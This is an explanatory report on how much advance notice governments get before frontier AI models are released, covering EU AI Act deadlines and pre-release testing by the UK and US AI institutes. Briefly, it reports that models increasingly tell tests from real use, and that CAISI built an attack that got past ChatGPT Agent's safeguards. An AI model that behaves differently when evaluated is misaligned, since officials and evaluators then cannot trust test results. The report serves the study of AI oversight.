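# Advance notice to governments before frontier AI model releases

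## What advance notice is and how to measure it

Advance notice is information about a specific upcoming AI model that a government receives before the developer releases the model. It concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Governments want advance notice because such a model may help people break into computer networks or make biological weapons, and defences against either take time to put in place. Officials may learn of a model through a legal duty to notify them during training, an invitation to test it, or a safety report that the developer files around launch. Sometimes they hear nothing until after an incident.

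Advance notice is a recent practice. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, writes that until about 2024 a government would first learn of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. At the AI Seoul Summit that year, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training, and to share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments. Several laws and schemes have since set notice periods in days. The number of days means little unless one also knows which event they count down to and what officials have in the meantime.

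### From training to release

In pre-training, the first major stage of development, developers feed a model enormous amounts of text, images or audio. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of its network act on one another. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The figure is the total number of operations in the run, not the number per second.

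A government could learn of the model before any of this starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies notify the government of planned frontier training runs, with a duty to submit risk assessments added later as models grow more capable. Notice could also come when the run passes a compute threshold, such as the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Because such a threshold is a fixed amount of compute, larger runs reach it at an earlier stage of training, when there is less of a model to describe. A run that will end at 10^27 FLOP passes 10^25 when it is one per cent complete.

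Post-training comes next. Developers refine the raw model with further examples and rewards, alternating between training and testing until the results satisfy them. The tests begin to show what the near-finished model can do, and a worrying result could itself trigger notice to a government. Some companies have made qualified commitments to give such notice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which says the company would "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The assessors gave the company half marks for information sharing and asked for more precision. That seems fair, since the wording doesn't commit the company to sharing anything.

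A company's own staff may use a model before its release, increasingly to automate AI research. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that this use isn't visible from outside, so regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Notice at this stage therefore depends on the developer. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers disclose a model's capabilities, its uses inside the company, its safeguards and its governance, partly for the private periodic reports that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice require. Because periodic reports follow the calendar, however, one may arrive months before a release or a week after it. Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only internally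 is open to dispute. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out readings on both sides and notes that providers of models within the Act's scope have some duties to assess risk before they put a model on the market.

The release itself often happens in stages. Trusted partners, which are selected organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure, may get the model early, mainly to strengthen their defences. Wider customers usually get it through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one program sends requests to another. Customers send questions and get answers through the API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can change or withdraw access. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download, and nobody can recall the copies. A government could get notice before any of these stages.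 But developers have no technical need to follow them in order, and if one publishes the weights on the day post-training ends, officials have no intermediate stage in which to catch up. Developers also keep improving models after launch, as Bengio and colleagues describe, so a system may gain abilities with no new launch date to give notice of.

### Four things that the word "notice" covers

A report that a government "had 30 days' notice" may refer to things as different as an email, a dossier, a login and a veto.

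The most limited form of advance notice is telling a government that a model exists. Suppose a company tells a ministry that it will start a training run in March, finish in June and release the model in the autumn. Officials can reserve staff time for the summer, but they know almost nothing about the model.

Officials learn more when the developer gives them documents. Belfield lists what a developer could provide even before training: the expected compute, a description of the training data, the expected level of capability, the location and security of the computing cluster, and the names of the outside testers and how many weeks they will have. He argues that officials can check these items against one another, because compute, data and training time are roughly proportional to capability. Officials could then question a company that reports a very large training run but expects modest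 capabilities. Still, they are relying on the developer's account of its own model.

Governments that test a model themselves do not have to rely on the developer's account of it, but testing takes days and skilled staff. Access to the model is not enough on its own. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that CISA, the US civilian cyber defence agency, had received Anthropic's model Mythos Preview about a week earlier, and that the White House had not yet set clear parameters for how the agency should use it.

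The right to hold a release back is a legal power. A government can have the notification, the documents and the login without it, and can also have authority over a model without access to it. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which is published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the current American early-access scheme but disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. Developers may still find it hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". A government may also find a power to stop a model in a quite different body of law. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) recounts that an export-control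 order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026.

### Lead time and usable lead time

Lead time is the number of days between the moment officials learn of a coming model and the release that the notice concerns. It overstates what they have to work with, because they must spend some of those days finding out what they are dealing with. Usable lead time is the remainder. Write L for the lead time, A for the days it takes to get access, T for testing and D for reaching a decision. Then

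U = L − (A + T + D).

Suppose a developer gives 30 days' notice. Officials need 5 days to agree confidentiality terms and set up secure access, 14 days to test the model, and 4 days to settle what the results mean and who should act. That leaves 7 days before release for anything that depends on their decision, such as warning hospitals, requesting stronger safeguards or distributing a software patch.

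Modest changes in the assumptions move the answer a good deal. The figures below are equally illustrative.

| Case | L | A | T | D | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 30 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| Access arranged before the notice period | 30 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 12 |
| Four weeks of testing | 30 | 5 | 28 | 4 | −7 |
| Two weeks' notice | 14 | 5 | 14 | 4 | −9 |
| Ninety days' notice | 90 | 5 | 14 | 4 | 67 |

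A negative number means that the model was released before officials reached a decision. The EU Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days of testing, or four calendar weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation by miclchen, includes this provision and lists the access that outside testers have had. miclchen assembled it with an AI model's help and only spot-checked the entries, so the figures are better treated as leads than as findings. For recent models, they range from three working days for the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to about four weeks before launch for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Outside testers of the older GPT-4o began about two and a half months before its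 launch in May 2024, though OpenAI did not state how long each of them had access.

The formula assumes that each step ends before the next begins, but a ministry can alert its cyber agency while testers are still working. U therefore measures the time for action that depends on the test results, and a government may do other useful things sooner. Access days (A) run until staff can start work, even if the password arrives earlier, so CISA's week with Mythos Preview may count towards A.

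A large U does not prove that an arrangement is good. Cutting the testing in the base case to three days raises U from 7 days to 18, but officials would then have plenty of time to act and very little knowledge to guide them.

### Which release, and how many days at most

When a developer releases a model in stages, the lead time has several possible end points. Executive Order 14409 provides for government access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, also puts government access before a narrower release to trusted partners. Other accounts are less specific. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, wrote of access before "any wider release", and De Mooy wrote of access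 before release, which many readers will take to mean the public launch.

The two readings can differ by weeks. Suppose that partners get the model 14 days before the public does, about the length of the gated rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that De Mooy mentions. A 30-day notice period that ends at partner access then starts 44 days before the public launch, and one that ends at the public launch starts only 16 days before partner access. Officials in the base case need 23 days to get access, test and decide. If their 30 days end at partner access, they finish a week before partners get the model and three weeks before the public does. If the 30 days end at the public launch, partners have already had the model for a week when officials decide.

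The day partners get the model matters more if the concern is that one of their employees will leak or misuse it. If the concern is mass misuse, the public launch matters more, and the partner stage is part of the preparation.

The order's wording also makes 30 days a maximum. Developers would give access for "up to" 30 days, so a developer that offers two days would comply. In the base case, those two days would leave officials 21 days short. The maximum protects developers from delay, but officials would be guaranteed time only if there were also a minimum. An earlier draft set the maximum at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the cut, arguing that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. De Mooy objects that even the shorter period has no stated start, grounds for extension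 or consequence when it runs out. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework that might settle these points was still unpublished on 13 October 2026.

### Early notice and informative notice

Notifying officials earlier would give them more time, but developers have less to report early on. Before training, a developer knows its planned compute and data but can only forecast the result. Belfield, who favours notice at this stage, grants that the forecast can be wrong because training is not an exact science. Bengio and colleagues say some capabilities are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. They also find that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, neither of which a notice about the pre-training run would cover.

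Compute thresholds have the same weakness. Legislators like compute because it is measurable and knowable in advance, but De Mooy calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can plan a run to end just under the threshold, better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP, and post-training that uses little compute can change what a model does without crossing any threshold. A cyber agency can learn from a notice at the start of training that it should expect a stronger model in the autumn, but it can hardly learn which software the model will be able to break into.

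A few weeks before launch, a government can learn about the particular model, which it cannot do from a compute forecast, but little time remains before release. The model is nearly finished, the developer has test results, and government testers can test it on the systems they worry about. Their findings are still incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they once did, so testing may miss a dangerous ability. miclchen cautions that the version testers receive may also differ in important ways from the one the developer releases.

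Early notice leaves more of the late-notice period for testing. A testing institute that knows in spring when training will end can reserve staff and agree access terms beforehand, which raises the usable days in the table from 7 to 12. Companies have a reason to resist early notice, because training dates and compute give competitors clues to release plans and costs. Belfield answers that a developer can share the sensitive parts with its home government alone. This keeps them from competitors, provided the government keeps them confidential.

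### Awareness or preparation

Seven or even thirty days' notice can seem negligible or sufficient, and the evidence on particular schemes and defences is relevant to both views.

Short notice makes officials aware of a coming model but gives them too little time to prepare. Belfield thinks governments could more easily prepare cyber and police responses, adapt schools and universities, and retrain workers if they were warned before the model's training begins. A ministry can't retrain a workforce in a week, and notice in the last month before launch would let ministers hear about the model before the press reports it but leave the country about as exposed as before.

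The other position is that a few weeks suffice if the preparation is targeted. Executive Order 14409 seems to rest on this idea. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers and the government together choose trusted partners who get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. On this view, officials have to reach the operators of the systems that the particular model can attack, rather than prepare a whole society, and those operators may be few enough to reach in a month.

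Belfield does not name a minimum number of days, and the order does not say that 30 are enough. Much of the disagreement is empirical and depends on how long the shortest worthwhile defensive task takes. But targeted preparation also requires knowing what to prepare for, and that information comes mostly from notice given close to release. Anyone who thinks a few weeks are enough therefore has to show both that defenders can work that fast and that testers can tell them in time what to work on. Those who consider short notice useless and ask for months instead have to explain what officials should prepare for while the model is still half trained.

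## Notice under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials receive an early notice with little detail and, months later, a detailed document that may not arrive until launch day. The Act is a 2024 regulation whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The rules apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

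Article 51 determines which models pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the Union market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model. Article 52 contains the duty to notify. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. Except for incident reports, Article 55 sets no deadline for giving officials any of this information.

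Those dates come from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a set of voluntary commitments drafted by independent experts. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with Article 55.

### The two-week notification

A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that the model will. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change this deadline; the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no change. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package did postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and it banned systems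 that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

How early a provider gives notice depends on when it knows that its model will cross the threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers usually know this before training starts, because they have to plan a large run and allocate computing power to it in advance, and can therefore estimate the total. The Commission expects them to make that estimate before the main pre-training run and to notify within two weeks if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep track of its compute and notify if the total is going to cross it.

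The total includes nearly all computation that adds to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning before release and generating private synthetic training data, even data the developer discards. When a developer distils a model, training it to reproduce what a larger "parent" model can do, the smaller model's total need not include the parent's training. Estimates may be off by 30 per cent. A company that estimates 8×10^24 FLOP in good faith could therefore end at 1.04×10^25, just above the threshold, and would notify only after discovering that it had crossed it.

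The notification can be very short. Under the guidelines, it should include the amount of compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider estimated it. It need not include a capability forecast, test results or a planned release date. Without the release date, officials cannot work out the lead time from the notification. They may well learn more through the "close informal cooperation" that the AI Office encourages during training, but the company decides how much to tell them.

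### The safety framework and the Model Report

Signatories of the Code must next give the AI Office their safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks and how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. They must confirm the framework four weeks after notifying the Commission or two weeks before placing the model on the market, whichever comes first, at the latest. They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. A company that uses all the time allowed could therefore confirm its framework 14 days before launch, and officials would receive it about 7 days before launch.

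A framework covers the company's models in general, so officials learn from it how the company will judge the new model but little about the model itself. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its existing models has reached, and it may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. This estimate could be more useful than the compute figure to a ministry that plans a year ahead, although it is the company's own forecast and doesn't identify a particular model.

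The Model Report contains the substantive information about a model. The company uses it to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, describe its safeguards and security measures, and attach any available reports from outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market, so regulators are not guaranteed to receive it before release.

The Code permits a company to delay the full report by up to 15 business days, or three calendar weeks, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must justify accepting the risks and describe any material change in the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the description of the safeguards and the outside evaluators' reports. With the maximum delay, L in the formula for usable lead time would be −21 for the full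 report.

The company will have most of this information before launch, because the Code requires it to finish a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market. But developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so an earlier filing date would require the company either to submit a draft or to stop changing the model for a while before launch. The Code's stated purpose in permitting the delay is to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model".

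A Model Report that arrives too late to give advance notice of its own model can still give advance notice of the next one. It must outline the techniques the company intends to use over the following six months, and how future versions and more advanced models may differ in what they can do and how they tend to behave.

After launch, the company must update the report if it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because of further post-training or access to new tools. If the company makes the change, it must complete the update before customers get the new version, but it then has five business days to give the AI Office access. Officials may therefore read about the change a week after users have it. The permitted delay of 15 business days also applies to updates. For its most capable models, a company must also update the report every six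 months, unless the model has not changed, is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable comparison model, or will have a more capable successor on the market within a month. Serious incidents have separate deadlines of two to fifteen days.

### A worked example

The figures here are assumptions, chosen for easy arithmetic, and describe no actual company. A developer that has signed the Code has a cluster that delivers 4×10^19 FLOP per second without interruption. It trains a model with 5×10^26 FLOP in total and launches it in the EU 60 days after the run ends. The cluster reaches the threshold after

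10^25 ÷ (4×10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days,

and finishes the run after

5×10^26 ÷ (4×10^19) = 12,500,000 seconds, or about 145 days.

The launch falls on day 205. If the two weeks start when the model actually crosses the threshold, the notification is due on day 17, which is 188 days before launch.

| What the AI Office receives | Latest day | Days before launch | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
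| Notification, if the developer estimates its compute 30 days before the run | −16 | 221 | Compute |
| Notification, if the developer waits until it crosses the threshold | 17 | 188 | Compute |
| Safety framework, after notification on day 17 | 52 | 153 | The company's procedures |
| Model Report | 205 | 0 | Case for accepting the risks, safeguards |
| Model Report with the full permitted delay | 226 | −21 | The same |

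Day 17 is later than the Commission expects for a run like this one, because a developer that planned for fifty times the threshold knew from the start that it would cross it. Waiting could also make the notice less informative. The developer has to report the amount of compute that triggered the duty, which is 5.0×10^26 FLOP if the trigger was its own estimate. If the trigger was the actual crossing, the developer could argue that reporting 1.0×10^25 FLOP is enough, and officials would not know how large the model was going to be.

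On day 17 the run is 12 per cent complete, so there is no finished model to test, and the notification does not give officials access. Subtracting the base case's 23 days for access, testing and a decision from the 188 days' notice therefore gives a misleading usable lead time of 165 days. If the developer lets officials test a near-final version 30 days before launch, they have 7 usable days, as in the base case, whether the notification came on day 17 or two weeks before the run. They can use the other months to prepare for the testing, provided that the company tells them when it plans to launch.

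The long lead time also depends on the size of the run. Suppose a smaller developer's cluster delivers 2×10^18 FLOP per second and its run unexpectedly ends at 1.2×10^25 FLOP. The developer would cross the threshold on day 58, finish on day 69 and have until day 72 to notify the Commission. If it notified on the last day and launched ten days after the run ended, the Commission would learn of the model about a week before the public.

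### Which launch counts, and whether the duty begins before it

The Code's deadlines depend on when the model is first supplied on the EU market, whether paid or free. The guidelines' examples of supply include an API, a public download, a chatbot and a copy on a customer's own machines. A developer that launches in the United States in March and in Europe in May can therefore file its Model Report in May, two months after people elsewhere could start using the model against European targets. A trusted-partner stage might also count as first supply if one of the partners is in Europe, but not if all of them are American.

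The Act's definition of a general-purpose model complicates notice before release, because it leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A company could therefore argue that it has nothing to notify while it is still training a model. But then the duty to notify when a model *will* meet the threshold would have almost no purpose. According to the Act's recitals, providers should know before training ends whether a model will meet it. The Commission's reading, which counts a model's life from the start of the large pre-training run, seems better. Its guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

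Officials have since made remarks that are hard to reconcile with the guidelines. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes one as saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply to models in testing at all. The official was answering a question about incidents and may not have had Article 52 in mind. Taken literally, however, the remark would mean that the duty to notify starts before training but nobody enforces it until after training.

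### Contesting the classification

A provider that thinks the presumption is wrong for its model can argue in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results to support this, and strongly advises the provider to add the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods and expected use of tools. So a provider that contests its classification tells officials far more about its model than one that accepts it.

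A provider's appeal to safeguards will not work, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risks those safeguards are meant to reduce. The Commission does consider how far the model exceeds the compute threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models at the time of notification. A provider whose model used 1.2×10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of success than one whose model used 5×10^26, and that chance should improve as the leading models get stronger.

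Contesting the classification doesn't suspend any of the company's duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting the company's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model leaves the class as soon as the company is informed, and the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

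The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The duties then begin only when the company learns of the decision, which may well be after launch. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Modified models

The Commission treats everything that a provider builds from one large pre-training run as the same model, before and after release. A provider therefore starts a new model when it does a new pre-training run, but not when it further post-trains an existing model. A company could notify the Commission in spring and release three increasingly capable versions over the following year without sending another notification under Article 52. The AI Office would learn about the later versions through updates to the Model Report if the company had signed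 the Code. This gap in notification matters more as post-training accounts for more of the improvement in models.

As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Act presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider has to notify.

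For the model in the worked example, a third of the original training compute is about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, or 48 days on the same cluster. If the company modifying a model doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, a third of the threshold applies instead, which is 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or about 23 hours on that cluster. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach either level. Modifications that use less compute will normally not lead to a notification, even if they change the model's behaviour substantially.

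### Companies that did not sign the Code

The Commission's list of signatories to the code of practice includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* (2025) reported that Meta, the prominent exception, would not sign.

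The Act still requires a company outside the Code to notify within two weeks and to meet the same duties under Article 55. But the company has not committed to the Code's dates for the framework, the Model Report and the updates. The Commission expects it instead to report the measures it has taken and explain how they meet the Act's requirements, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. The Commission also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, throughout the model's life. Officials might hear nothing about a non-signatory's model beyond the FLOP figure, or they might ask about it during training and learn more than any signatory has to tell them before launch.

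Small companies that sign may be exempt from some reporting commitments. Developers outside the EU that send no notification are a separate problem.

### Practice since August 2026

In the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. It expected companies that were training or planning a systemic-risk model on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks of that date. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Commission extends this grace period to the model's whole lifecycle, which it defines broadly enough that later versions from the same pre-training run would be included. Since 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover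 or €15 million. It can also fine a provider for failing to notify.

It is hard for outsiders to tell how early companies notify in practice. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secrets, but not the notifications or when they arrived. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report of one notification under the Act, which OpenAI made about an incident, the hack of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, rather than a coming model. The 188 days in the worked example are what the rules would allow, not a record of any company's practice.

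More is public about the questions the Commission has sent. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests were sent on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv had reported the requests by 26 August, so the earlier date is probably right.

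The Commission sent companies two sets of questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq reports that more than thirty companies received the copyright questions. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* names OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, and Virkkunen confirmed that Chinese companies also received questions.

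According to Mondaq, the safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Officials should learn a good deal from the answers about how a company works, but perhaps little about its next release. Virkkunen also said that the Commission had enclosed guidance on how companies should have outsiders evaluate their models, because the models had become harder to assess and testers needed enough time. If companies follow the guidance, Model Reports would include better results from outside evaluators, but would still be due only at launch.

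On 11 October, 48 days after the requests went out, Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The companies took some of that time to answer. Even so, officials evidently need weeks to review documents of this kind, and when a Model Report arrives on launch day, the entire review takes place after the release.

The AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Only some of them read notifications, because the office also supervises AI systems that model providers build themselves and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, add capacity, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Brando Benifei, who led the European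 Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers the office's staffing nowhere near sufficient.

The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export-control orders, and that an anonymous EU official admitted it could happen again. Neither more staff nor a notification under Article 52 would have shortened that wait, because the obstacle was another government's decision.

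## Pre-release testing by the UK and US AI institutes

Under the EU AI Act, officials can know for months that a model is coming without being able to try it. In Britain and the United States, government testers often use a model before its release, but only because the developer lets them. The British testers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The American testers work at a small Commerce Department centre that opened as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

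### How an early-access window works

The testing depends on agreements that developers sign voluntarily. CAISI's agreements provide for evaluation before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow testing in classified settings, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 press release from NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Experts from other agencies may take part. AISI also tests models before and after release "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in an answer included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

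The developer then supplies a version of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards such as trained refusals can hide a model's abilities. A model that refuses to write malicious code scores zero on a hacking test, even if it is capable of writing it. Tests of an unprotected version show what someone could do with the model after bypassing its safeguards or stealing its weights. Testers also need the protected version to measure how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

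The joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 illustrates the work involved. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe five steps. Staff first ran trial versions of their evaluations on a development set of tasks and read the results by hand for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted the prompts and test environments, then ran the full set. Some faults remained, so they returned to the development tasks to reduce them, ran the full set again and wrote up their findings. In the American hacking test alone, o1 had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges from public competitions, or 400 runs of up to 100 messages each. Specialists from CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed transcripts.

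The institutes gave OpenAI their initial findings before the release, and OpenAI was free to decide how to use them. The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

Neither institute can veto a release. In January 2026, Narayan answered a parliamentary question about what the government could do to delay or prohibit a release if AISI found a serious risk that the model would help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentioned procurement law that can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, legislation on chemical and biological incidents, and AISI's work with the companies, but no power to stop a release.

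Testers can still have an effect when they find something the developer wants to fix. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a third-party summary of an OpenAI statement, CAISI found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A fix that quick is possible even in a very short testing window. But if testers find that the model itself is unusually good at hacking, the developer can't patch that overnight, and defenders need time to prepare, which they may not have before the release.

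### How many days testers have had

According to AISI's *Blog*, the UK's AISI had begun testing models before release by February 2024, and that April it agreed to test models jointly with the US institute and share access to them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the US institute in August 2024.

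The institutes then ran two joint tests that autumn. They tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and published their evaluation 28 days later, on 19 November. They tested o1 during "a limited period of access" before its release on 5 December and published their evaluation 13 days after the release. The public, and any government that neither institute had briefed, saw the results only after the models were released.

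By 2025 some of the testing had become continuous. According to the summary of OpenAI's statement, from May AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 every week, with access to non-public tools. It is unclear from this when AISI first had access to GPT-5. AISI also examined a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that year.

According to miclchen's compilation, which has been only partly checked, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Other statements show that AISI had access to models before release, but not for how many days. In Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a transcript of House of Lords proceedings on 16 June, a minister says that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new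 AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

| Model | Institute | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (2024) | AISI and CAISI | Before release |
| o1 (2024) | AISI and CAISI | A "limited period" before release |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | AISI | Weekly safeguard tests from May |
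| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | AISI | Before release, as a snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | AISI | Three working days (unconfirmed) |
| Mythos and Fable (2026) | AISI | Before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | AISI | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | AISI | None before release |

"Before release" could mean two days or two months, so most of these entries can't be used in the formula for usable lead time (U). The figure of three working days for Opus 4.6 is specific enough to use. If officials first hear of the model when testing starts and need only one day to decide what to do, testers must finish within two days for U to reach even zero. However, AISI may have known earlier that the model was coming.

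Developers also control some of what the public can learn about these testing periods. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside evaluators may publish independent work on a released model, but that results from pre-release testing fall under a confidentiality agreement or need its approval. OpenAI also has the final say over its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models. Its survey answer concerns outside evaluators in general, and governments may have negotiated better terms.

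One agency may get access to a model while others that need it do not. AISI had published its evaluation of Mythos Preview by late April 2026, more than six weeks before CISA received the model.

### What a short window does to the results

A developer can give testers more days by sharing an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, but the testers then evaluate a different version from the one released. The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff worked around the tool and formatting problems with new prompts and simple error recovery, but cautioned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

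Such workarounds are part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities. Elicitation takes time, and the public has far more time than the testers. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to discover techniques that would improve on the measured performance, and wrote that a longer evaluation with more resources would support clearer conclusions. AISI has since found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes its measured capability. Testers who set a low limit to finish on time may therefore report that a model can't do something it can.

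The o1 results also differed between the two institutes. On the American hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model 35 per cent. On British tasks that a technical non-expert might manage, o1 solved 79 per cent and the best comparison model 90 per cent, and at apprentice level both solved 46 per cent. The institutes used different tasks and different software around the model, so these figures don't contradict each other. But only the American results would have led an official to think o1 was better at hacking than the comparison models.

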